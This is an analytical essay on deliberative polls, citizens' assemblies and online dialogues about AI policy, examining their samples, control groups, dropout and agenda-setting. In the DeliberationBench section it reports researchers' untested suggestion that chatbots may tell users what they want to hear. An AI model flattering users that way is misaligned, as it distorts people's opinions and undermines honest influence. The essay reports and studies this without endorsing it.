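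The seven-country experiment already offers some evidence, because Lundgren and Tallberg checked whether people's choices changed as they went along. Random order meant that each area of AI was equally likely to come first. Compared with the first three choices, the preference for government over technology firms was 4.0 points stronger in the middle three and 2.9 points stronger in the last three. The average over all nine was 2.9 points, so the preference in the first three choices must have been roughly

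2.9 − (0 + 4.0 + 2.9) / 3 = 0.6 points

or close to nothing. People may simply have become better at reading the proposals, but then the preference for safety should have grown in proportion, and it didn't. By the same calculation, safety was already about 12 points ahead in the first three choices. Most respondents who favoured safety probably did so before the survey began, whereas many of those who favoured government authority seem to have settled on it while answering.

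## Do people change their minds after deliberating?

People might change the answers they gave in an online survey after a weekend of reading and discussion. Deliberative polls test this by surveying people before and after they deliberate. In the polls about AI, many participants changed their answers, but people in comparison groups who hadn't discussed AI sometimes did too, and the difference in how much the two groups changed was usually modest. Participants most consistently became more accepting of particular uses of AI, especially when users can see and control what the system does.

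### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. A typical one has five steps.

1. A polling firm recruits a representative sample of the public and surveys its members before they see any material.
2. Participants receive a briefing that sets out several proposals, with arguments for and against each. Outside advisers check it for balance.
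3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, which the organisers form at random.
4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original survey again.

Most of these polls also have a control group, whose members answer both surveys but usually do nothing in between. Participants don't have to agree on anything, unlike the members of a citizens' assembly, who write joint recommendations.

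The polls about AI mostly took place by video on a Stanford platform, with software as the moderator. The software gives each speaker up to 45 seconds before the next person's turn (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Polarization*). It also prompts people who haven't spoken and intervenes if someone is abusive.

The method is meant to show what the public would think if everyone had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* quotes Fishkin as saying that one set of AI polls "revealed the public's considered judgments". His claim is about a hypothetical public, since most people will never spend a weekend on AI policy. It holds only if the people who stay until the last survey resemble everyone else and the event informs them without steering them.

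### Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta and the Stanford lab held a deliberative poll in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how AI chatbots should behave. Chatbots have changed so much since then that the opinions are now mainly of historical interest, but this is still the most fully documented deliberative poll on AI. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that YouGov surveyed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 and assigned the other 1,502 to control groups. In total, 1,545 people took part and 1,108 controls completed both surveys.

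The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page that the shift "underscores the value of informed discussion in shaping public opinion".

We can't tell from the published figures whether discussion caused the shift. Chang and colleagues compare participants with controls on the policy proposals but not on this question, so the control groups may have become more positive too. The American rise amounts to about 18 of 393 people. Over the same period, the share of American participants who had tried ChatGPT or a similar tool rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, and some of them may have come to like AI by using it.

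For the proposals, Chang and colleagues calculated

difference in differences = participants' change − control group's change

This removes any change that would have happened without the event, as long as both groups would otherwise have changed equally. One proposal was that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible even if the user isn't informed. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), German participants went from 2.76 to 2.07, which looks like a clear effect of deliberation. But the German controls went from 3.53 to 3.02 without deliberating:

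−0.69 − (−0.50) = −0.19

A difference that small could easily be due to chance. In Brazil, participants' scores fell by 0.61 and controls' by 0.09, a statistically significant difference of −0.52.

With 36 proposals in four countries, there were 144 such comparisons. Thirty were significant (11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States). Chance alone would produce about seven (144 × 0.05), so the event did change some opinions. On most proposals, though, participants' opinions didn't change detectably more than the controls' did.

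The table shows some of the proposals with the most notable results. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use past conversations, even if the user isn't informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed | 0.05 | −0.39 | 0.90* | 0.00 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 0.57* | 0.33 | 0.99* | 0.51* |
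| Let people use chatbots in their relationships without the other person knowing | −0.73* | 0.45* | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Draw on international organisations' perspectives, even if they conflict with local ones | −0.55* | −0.09 | 0.49* | −0.25 |

Participants turned against chatbots that secretly use old conversations and became more favourable to ones that let users inspect and delete those conversations. Both shifts occurred in all four countries, and they are more useful to a chatbot designer than the share of people who feel positive about AI. Other opinions moved in opposite directions in different countries, so deliberation doesn't seem to lead people everywhere to the same conclusions.

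A significant difference between participants and controls doesn't always mean that participants changed their minds. German participants barely changed their views on using chatbots secretly in relationships (−0.12). The controls' ratings fell by 0.57, which produced most of the apparent rise of 0.45. The controls had started more favourable than the participants and ended close to them. The two German groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, compared with one in the United States, which makes the German results less trustworthy.

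Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions deserve attention too, because participants kept them after hearing the counter-arguments. That is reasonable, although a participant's opinion could also stay the same because they weren't listening.

### AI in Norwegian public services

A Norwegian study used a better comparison. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked people about three decisions that AI might help officials make: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and whom to release on parole.

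The researchers ran two online events in June and September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They divided 207 people into two groups, one to discuss AI and the other carbon capture and storage. Arnesen explains in *Enhancing public sector AI* that each group received a briefing on its own subject and spent five hours in discussion and question sessions. Both groups attended an event and were treated as people whose opinions matter, so those experiences alone can't explain a difference between the groups.

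Both groups rated the three uses of AI before and after, on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly).

| Use of AI | AI group, before | AI group, after | Carbon group, before | Carbon group, after | Difference in differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | 0.9 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 0.8 |
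| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | 1.0 |

The AI group moved from roughly neutral to "support somewhat" on refugees and sick leave, and from slight opposition to slight support on parole. These are large changes for an afternoon, and relative to the length of the scale, they are bigger than most of the changes in Meta's forum. The Research Council of Norway paid for the project, so a technology company's sponsorship can't explain the changes.

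Arnesen and colleagues present the result as experimental evidence for the link earlier studies found between knowledge of AI and support for it. Participants did report knowing more afterwards. But the experiment tested the effect of the whole event, where people also heard arguments, met experts and listened to one another, and any of these could have raised support. Kahan and colleagues gave people balanced information about nanotechnology without making them more favourable on the whole, so learning about a technology doesn't reliably increase support for it. The results may differ because the Norwegians judged specific tasks in public services, while Kahan's participants judged a technology in general.

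### A state law and AI agents

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on proposals from a Colorado law about algorithms that make or inform decisions about people in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants and 273 controls for the country as a whole, and 52 participants and 67 controls for Colorado.

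With samples that small, the Colorado part can detect only large differences. If about half of each group supported a proposal, the gap between the groups would have to be about 18 points to rule out chance, compared with 9 points nationally. Measuring how individuals changed would be more precise, but 52 people is still a small sample.

Considered judgements about a law can also go out of date quickly. Colorado has since narrowed this law, and organisations that use such algorithms no longer have to adopt a detailed risk management policy or complete a lengthy impact assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Someone who supported the original duties after a day of discussion might think the new version is too weak, or that it is a sensible compromise.

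The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Its corporate partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing.

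Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* had already found, in a separate survey of more than a thousand people without deliberation, that about eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if that makes them slower. The forum adds some evidence that people keep this preference after discussion. But showing that discussion made people more open to risky uses would require knowing how the same participants answered beforehand and how a control group's answers changed.

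### Who stays until the last survey?

In Meta's forum, 38.9% of the people invited to deliberate completed the event, while 73.8% of the controls completed their two surveys, which took far less effort than giving up a weekend. So even if the organisers assigned people to the groups at random, those who finished were no longer randomly divided.

The difference-in-differences calculation deals with part of this problem, because it compares each group with its own starting point. It doesn't help if the people who stayed were readier to change. Suppose that half of those interested in the forum are curious about AI and would have warmed to it by 1 point over those weeks anyway, while the rest wouldn't have changed. If curious people make up 80% of the participants who finish and 60% of the controls who finish, the result is

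0.80 × 1 − 0.60 × 1 = 0.20

and deliberation appears to have raised support by 0.2 points when it did nothing. An error of that size couldn't explain the 1.15-point fall in Brazil, but it could turn some of the borderline results into significant ones.

In Meta's forum, only people who attended received the final survey. The organisers could have reduced the problem by sending it to everyone they had invited and comparing them all with the controls, as medical researchers routinely do in drug trials. This makes the measured effect smaller, because many of the invited people never deliberated, but it keeps the two groups comparable. The Norwegian study is less likely to have mismatched groups because both had to commit to the same five hours.

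Participants may also differ from the public before anyone drops out. In October 2023, 59.5% of American participants in Meta's forum had already used a chatbot. Pew found that only about a third of US adults were using them the following year. The questions differed, but the gap is wide. YouGov's weights covered age, sex, race and education, but not AI use.

In Norway, researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population register, and 207 (0.9%) took part. The register let the researchers compare participants with the people who declined, which is rarely possible. According to the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), the two groups were similar in sex, income and place of birth. But 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn, and 81% had voted in the last election, compared with 69%.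 Weighting the results by age, sex and county made almost no difference, but this is only partly reassuring because the weights didn't correct for education.

A related Norwegian study, summarised in fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, found that people were more willing to attend if they were paid more and if they didn't have to reveal their opinions publicly. Both measures should help organisers recruit more people who have no special interest in AI.

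### Does reading or discussion change people's minds?

Participants read a briefing, think it over, talk to strangers and listen to experts, and any of these stages may change their minds. Comparing them with controls who did nothing measures only the combined effect. If the briefing causes most of the change, a cheaper method such as the Dutch Information-Choice Questionnaire on carbon storage would work nearly as well as a weekend event, and the people who write the briefing would have a lot of influence over the outcome.

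Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tested whether discussion changes opinions during a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, and published the results in 2010. Half of the groups first discussed expanding the local airport, and the other half first discussed sharing tax revenue between towns. The researchers surveyed participants between the two discussions to compare the opinions of people who had discussed an issue with those of people who hadn't yet. Discussion changed opinions considerably on tax sharing, which few people had thought about, but little on the airport, a well-known local controversy.

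*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses three of the surveys from a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Before participants received any information, 57.0% of those who chose a side wanted to resume construction. This figure was 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session of discussion. But the undecided share of participants fell from about 36% to 25% after the materials, and then to 3% after the discussion. Discussion seems to have helped people make up their minds without favouring either side. The poll had no control group for each stage, so some people may have decided because the event was ending.

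The paper mainly tested whether AI agents modelled on real survey respondents could reproduce such a poll. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested what private reflection adds to group discussion. It assigned people to watch an irrelevant video, reflect alone, or reflect with help from an AI system. They all then discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three (391 groups in total). Because everyone took part in a discussion, the experiment can't show what discussion adds to reflection.

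To fully separate the effects of briefings and discussion, researchers could randomly assign people to get a briefing, a discussion, both or neither. Using briefings by authors with opposing views would also help, because vetting cannot make a single briefing neutral.

### Do groups push people to extremes?

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in 2002 that people who discuss an issue with like-minded people end up with more extreme views. Most of the arguments they hear support the side they began on, and they may exaggerate their opinions to fit in. If deliberative polls worked this way, the final survey would measure the effects of group pressure rather than what an informed public would think.

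Fishkin's method includes defences against polarisation, such as mixed groups, balanced briefings and experts from opposing sides. In 2022 Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues measured how each group's opinions changed on each issue in 21 deliberative polls, 2,601 cases in all. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more extreme. Studies of deliberation in general are less reassuring. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers, of which about half reported more polarisation and about half reported less.

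The results may differ because the groups had different mixes of opinion. Random assignment produces mixed groups only when the public is divided, and on some questions about AI it isn't. If 80% of people support a proposal, about two-thirds of randomly formed groups of ten will contain at least eight supporters. This problem would arise in a deliberative poll on whether companies should have to demonstrate control before building superintelligence, since 82% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey agreed that they should. Organisers could use the first survey to make sure each group includes several opponents.

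Goyal and colleagues studied polarisation in Meta's 2023 forum and in a larger one from 2022, in which 6,342 people from 32 countries discussed the "metaverse", Meta's plan for shared virtual worlds. The control group's opinions consistently moved closer together between the two surveys, though nobody had given them anything to discuss. Participants' opinions moved closer together on some questions and further apart on others. An organiser who measured only participants could therefore attribute to deliberation a convergence that comes from taking the same survey twice.

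They also measured whether people changed position relative to one another, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs who keep their order − pairs who swap) / all pairs

Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If their later ratings are 3, 5 and 7, they have moved closer together but are still in the same order, so τ is 1. If their later ratings are 5, 3 and 7, two of the three pairs have kept their order and one has swapped, so τ is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. In the two forums, τ was lower among participants than among controls on 97% and 93% of questions.

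Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of drifting towards the average. They may be right, but careless or random answers would also lower τ. Converse treated such unstable answers as evidence that people had no real opinion. A third survey some months later could help distinguish these explanations. People who had reconsidered should mostly keep their new positions, whereas random answers would reshuffle them again.

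Goyal and colleagues had an AI model classify 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups at a 2021 event for American students. Groups whose members expressed more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and so did the members of those groups who hadn't spoken about it. The link was stronger when speakers gave reasons, while introducing new information made no comparable difference. This pattern fits persuasion by good arguments better than simple conformity. But nobody varied the arguments at random, so groups that already leaned towards a proposal may just have found it easier to give reasons for it.

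### Who chooses the questions?

Deliberation can change how people choose between the options offered, even if those don't include the ones they want. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the output of deliberative polls "reflective opinions on constrained options". Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and the agenda was about how chatbots should interact with users. Participants could say that a chatbot shouldn't keep their conversations, but there was no proposal to stop companies from building more capable chatbots.

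The Industry-Wide Forum's agenda also took the technology for granted. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were about how people should use AI agents and what they find most valuable about them. Independent groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance. This guards against slanted material, but a briefing can be balanced on how to use agents without covering whether some agents should exist.

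Sponsors can also emphasise the results that suit them. In October 2024, Meta and the Stanford lab held a forum on AI agents with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the results broadly suggest that the public "supports a vision for personalized AI". Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* adds that participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers, and were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without telling them. A company that relied only on Meta's summary would miss these conditions on people's support.

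None of these events covered whether anyone should build superintelligence. The topics in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* are similarly practical, such as a poll in Taiwan about using AI to improve the quality of information. A forum on AI-powered wearable devices, such as smart glasses, came closer to the question of who should be in charge, but only for that technology. Meta lists "Who should decide the rules or norms that govern this technology?" among its guiding questions.

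Considered judgements are therefore missing on the questions where ordinary polls are weakest. Support for a ban on more powerful AI, for example, depended heavily on which alternative the AI Policy Institute offered. A deliberative poll could present three options together (no regulation, guardrails and a ban) and let participants ask opposing experts whether the guardrails would work. If the New Haven result applies to AI, opinions about superintelligence could change a lot, because few people have thought about it for long.

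### Deliberation as a yardstick for chatbots

People increasingly discuss politics with AI systems, and some researchers now use deliberative polls to judge whether those conversations influence people for the better. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, reason that people who disagree about a policy can still agree on fair ways to change someone's mind. If talking to a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll, they consider that some evidence that its influence is benign.

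They took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including the US part of Meta's 2023 forum, and recruited 4,088 people online. Three-quarters of these people discussed one of twelve policy topics with one of six AI models popular in 2025, such as GPT-5. The rest, a control group, talked to a model about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after their conversation.

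About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls, whether about AI or other policies, also tended to gain support after these conversations. The researchers found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel, so using a chatbot wasn't enough to produce it. The six models had much the same influence.

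Ten minutes with a chatbot moved people in a similar direction to a deliberative poll, without a group, a panel of experts or a weekend. This gives some support to the idea that arguments cause much of the change in such polls. But the similarity was only a tendency across many proposals. In the American part of Meta's forum, opinions on only four of 36 proposals changed significantly more among participants than among controls, so much of the AI part of the benchmark is probably noise. That noise should make any similarity harder to detect, so the real one may be stronger than it looks.

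The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but barely changed after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a stranger with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. General disagreement also fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations. Some of the fall in disagreement in the polls may have come from people answering the survey twice, since Meta's control groups also converged.

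A benchmark built on deliberative polls also has their faults. If participants moved the wrong way because a briefing left out an important argument, a chatbot that left out the same argument would score well, and one that included it could score badly. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls, and recommend investigating large disagreements one by one. They also expect the benchmark to need new polls, since opinions from 2023 about how chatbots should behave may already be out of date.

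## What do citizens' assemblies and online dialogues add?

A citizens' assembly is a small group of residents, drawn by lot, who learn about an issue, deliberate over several days and write recommendations. It has fewer people and more time than a deliberative poll, which ends with a second questionnaire instead. In Meta's 2023 forum, 1,545 people rated proposals that others had written, whereas assembly members work out which problems matter and what to do about them. Assemblies, like the small workshops on geoengineering, can therefore turn up reasons, conditions and ideas that pollsters hadn't thought of, but they can't show how many people share them.

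### How 7,000 letters became 40 people

In November 2025, forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers recruited them by sending a short questionnaire about AI to 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex, from the Federal Statistical Office. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 said they were willing and able to attend all four days, about 2.5% of those contacted.

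A plain lottery would have reproduced any imbalance among the volunteers. A stratified lottery avoids this by giving people from under-represented groups a better chance. Suppose that 60 graduates and 40 non-graduates volunteer for an assembly of 20, which should have 10 of each. Each graduate has a 10/60 chance of being chosen, or 17%, and each non-graduate has a 10/40 chance, or 25%. The Swiss organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and adjusted each volunteer's chance to meet all of them as closely as possible. When someone dropped out, they drew a replacement in the same way.

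The table compares the three groups. Political position is on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and a few people in each group didn't give theirs.

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Left (0–3) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Centre (4–7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

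People on the right were the least willing to volunteer. Going by these shares, about 74 respondents placed themselves at 8 or above and 11 of them volunteered (15%), compared with about 26% of those on the left. The lottery partly corrected this, since three members were on the right and four would have matched the survey. Volunteers were also somewhat better educated than other respondents, though that gap could be due to chance, and the lottery more than reversed it.

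The organisers could have balanced the assembly by attitude to AI, since the questionnaire had asked about it, but they didn't. Attitude to AI probably matters more here than education. Among respondents, 37% felt positive about AI's impact on society, 30% neutral and 31% negative, so a matching assembly would have had about 15 positive, 12 neutral and 13 negative members. It would still have matched only the one person in ten who answered the letter.

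If the 40 members were a simple random sample, their margin of error would be

1.96 × √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 40 ) = 0.155

or 15.5 percentage points. A proposal that 24 of the 40 supported (60%) could have the support of anywhere from 45% to 75% of the population. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes that people answer independently. By the fourth day the members had heard the same experts and argued with one another, and one persuasive person could have moved several votes.

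### What the Swiss members proposed

On the first weekend, the members heard from experts and politicians and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second weekend, they cut these to five, drafted proposals for each, voted where they disagreed, and edited the final wording together on a large screen. They ended with 20 proposals, some for politicians and some for society at large.

The survey asked people to choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* gives the share of respondents who chose each of the top three. The other figures in the table are estimates, converted from shares of all answers.

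| Priority | Chosen by | What the assembly proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy and personal data | 68% | Courses on data protection for all ages |
| Ethical guidelines and transparency | 41% | A law on good practice and an independent audit body |
| Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 40% | Nothing specific |
| Preventing unemployment, supporting workers | about 17% | Retraining, changes to unemployment insurance, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses |
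| Economic considerations | about 12% | Long-term funding for AI research |
| Equitable access | about 10% | Public education about AI and more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre |

The members gave work and social life far more space than the survey suggested they would. This doesn't show that deliberation changed their priorities, because someone limited to two answers may leave out jobs and still want a policy on them. In fact, 59% of respondents had said they were very or extremely concerned about job losses.

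The gap in the third row matters more for questions about transformative AI. In the survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their preamble, the members call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on its autonomous decisions, but none of their 20 proposals covers how to set such limits. The experts' choice of subjects may explain this. The report's outline of their sessions mentions data security, digital sovereignty, regulation and the resources AI needs, but not loss of control.

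The organisers may also have unintentionally influenced the results in their own favour. EPFL hosted the assembly, and one of its professors, Marcel Salathé, gave the main introduction to AI. One of the proposals is for lasting research funding, with EPFL named as an example recipient. The public might well agree, since 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% who trusted technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could not know what a different speaker would have told them.

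An assembly can propose ideas that a survey didn't ask about. In the questionnaire, 90% agreed that AI systems should tell people they are talking to a machine. The assembly's members proposed a label certifying that a person had made something, perhaps backed by a tamper-proof digital signature. If AI soon produces most text and images, labelling human work may be more practical than labelling AI output. Pollsters could now test the idea in a national survey.

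Nenad Stojanović, who co-founded the association that ran the assembly, says that the method "transforms intuitive opinion into reflective judgment". The 39 members who replied to the exit survey reported a significantly more favourable view of AI than before, in the statistical sense, but his claim is hard to check because no control group answered the same questions.

### Snohomish County and the 80% rule

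In the spring of 2026, an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, had the narrower task of advising the county government on its own use of AI. The organisers mailed 15,000 letters and used software to draw a representative group of 40, according to National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that only 32 came on the first day and 29 finished, although New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes 40 residents deliberating over three weekends. Losing 11 of 40 people can undo much of the balance a lottery creates, though the organisers tried to prevent dropouts by paying participants $500 and providing childcare.

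KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the best independent account, reports that 35 recommendations received the 80% of the vote needed to pass. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and a new oversight board that would include independent experts and community members. They agreed unanimously on just one recommendation, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem.

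Another recommendation was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job. It failed with 79% support, or 23 of 29 votes, one short of the number needed. The final report still lists it among several dozen recommendations with "broad support", meaning more than half the vote, but anyone who reads only the list of 35 would miss it.

The discussions were most informative about the conditions members would place on AI use. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit finds wrong more than 15% of the time, and others thought 5% was a better limit. A poll asking whether people support AI in county services would count both groups as supporters, or perhaps as opponents, without recording either limit. Members also discussed an AI tool that already helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. They worried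 less about the tool than about the county replacing the operators altogether.

The organisers' limits on the subject also affected the results. Jessica Rhodes, a member who described herself as very against AI, said the facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote recommendations on the topic in their own time, which the facilitators agreed to add as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, who directs the organising group Civic Genius, said they had to focus on what the county controls. This limit is a reasonable way to get usable advice, but it makes the 35 recommendations a poor guide to what members thought about AI as a whole. Another member, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to "basically just stop everything" and came to understand that this was "completely not an option". She may have been persuaded, since she said AI has good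 uses such as translation, but she had also learned which answers the assembly could give.

The county council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), but adopting the assembly's recommendations is a separate decision.

### A national assembly in Ireland?

Ireland has more experience of national citizens' assemblies than most countries, and a parliamentary committee there wants one on AI. The committee proposed it in its first interim report, as one of 85 recommendations (RTÉ, *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI*), and again in June 2026. The committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, argues that earlier assemblies "generated real momentum for action" (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He was still proposing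 an assembly on AI in November (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers 'AI dividend tax credit' for businesses*, 2026).

An assembly can create political momentum for a change without predicting how the public will vote on it. Irish voters legalised abortion in 2018 after an assembly had recommended it. In 2024 they rejected two constitutional amendments on family and care that grew out of another assembly's work. The British think tank Policy Exchange looked at places where a popular vote followed an assembly and found that the assemblies predicted the result poorly (*Citizens' Assemblies*, 2025). A lost referendum doesn't prove that an assembly reasoned badly, because most voters haven't spent several weekends on the subject and governments often change the wording before a vote. But it is evidence against treating an assembly's conclusions as current public opinion.

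### Online dialogues and bridging

Online dialogues are open-ended like assemblies but don't require meetings, so many more people can take part. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used an online dialogue to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle the topics of medical advice, vaccines and wars.

1. Participants read about the issue and answer an open question in their own words.
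2. Each participant sees some of the other answers and votes on whether they agree.
3. Software estimates how everyone would have voted on the answers they didn't see.
4. The software ranks the answers by how much agreement they get across different groups.

The last step is *bridging-based ranking*. In the version that Konya and colleagues used,

bridging score = agreement in the group that agrees least

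Here is an invented example with two groups of equal size.

| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Bridging score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban AI from writing political advertisements | 90% | 44% | 67% | 44% |
| AI should admit when it is unsure | 63% | 61% | 62% | 61% |

The ban would rank first by average, but it ranks second by bridging score because most Republicans reject it. Ranking by bridging score stops a large group from outvoting a small one and gives politicians a list of things they could do without strong opposition.

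The ranking also favours statements that nobody minds, which are often vague. The result depends on which groups the organisers compare. A statement might unite Democrats and Republicans while dividing people who expect to lose their jobs to AI from everyone else, and the ranking would not show this unless the organisers had recorded who expects to lose their job. With 30 people in a group, the margin of error is about 18 points, so if organisers compare twenty such groups, the lowest figure will often be low by chance.

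The estimated votes add uncertainty as well. In each of the three projects, more than 1,500 people cast nearly 100,000 votes on around 5,000 answers. That is roughly 20 votes per answer, so most of the votes behind a ranking are predictions.

Konya and colleagues guarded against this by checking the result with a survey. GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked answers into draft guidelines, experts and members of the public revised them, and a sample of 1,000 Americans then voted on the final version. Support was between 75% and 81%, and at least 70% in every demographic group. The process took two weeks and cost about $10,000. Konya works for Remesh, whose platform the team used. The voters also had no rival guidelines to choose from, and the AI Policy Institute's questions about a ban showed how far support can fall when people are offered something they like better. Still, putting an assembly's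 or a dialogue's ideas to a fresh sample is the right way to measure what share of the public supports them.

The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, the best-known series of such exercises on AI. Round 9, about AI in democracy, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. The organisers state that it is "not a nationally representative opinion poll". They recruited people through Prolific, and 67% were under 35. Participants were also more urban and more active online than the world's population.

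Half of the participants wanted an AI to help them understand community issues while they made the decision themselves, and 4% wanted an AI to decide for them. Even when told to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 71% said it should never set a criminal sentence. The dialogue's main contribution is a reason participants gave for such answers. One of the most widely accepted statements was that humans should decide because they are "the ones affected". An ordinary poll would count people who hold that view in the same 71% as people who fear mistakes, although a more accurate AI might persuade only the second group.

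The Collective Intelligence Project doesn't always keep to its own caveat. It writes that "the public" rejects AI that takes over democratic decisions, but a sample of 1,103 mostly young Prolific users can't establish that. The statement about who is affected also lacked a consensus. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with it, so it may not have had a majority in the least convinced group.

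### Would a second assembly reach the same conclusions?

If a different 40 people would have written different proposals, the first set reflects those 40 more than the public. Some evidence suggests that assemblies tend to agree on broad principles. Belgium held a panel of 60 citizens on AI from February to April 2024 (Missions Publiques, 2024). Davies (2024), in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, found that many of the Belgian panel's nine main messages resembled those of a British panel from the previous year. But Davies's organisation had run the British panel, and general messages are easy to match.

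The Swiss and Snohomish assemblies had different organisers and tasks, but both also wanted people to stay in control of decisions and a new public body to check AI systems. This agreement is unsurprising, since surveys already show wide support for human control and oversight. New assemblies in the same places would be less likely to repeat specifics such as the Swiss proposal for a certificate for human-made work or the Snohomish argument over 5% and 15%.

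Youngblood told Barrett and Greene that different tables at the Snohomish assembly had come up with similar ideas, "which suggests that those ideas will have broad appeal". But the tables weren't independent, because the organisers moved people between them and everyone had heard the same speakers.

Chance alone would make two assemblies differ on close votes. Suppose each assembly has 29 randomly chosen members who vote independently, and a recommendation needs 24 votes to pass. The table shows how often it would pass, depending on how many residents would support it if they had all deliberated.

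| Support among all residents | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | 23% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 85% | 74% |
| 95% | over 99% |

A second assembly would almost certainly approve the recommendations that had nearly everyone's support. For a recommendation with 80% support among residents, two assemblies would reach the same verdict only about half the time:

0.46 × 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.50

The proposal on replacing employees failed by one vote and could easily have passed in an assembly with different members. Real assemblies probably differ more than this, because their members influence one another and write their own proposals before voting on them.

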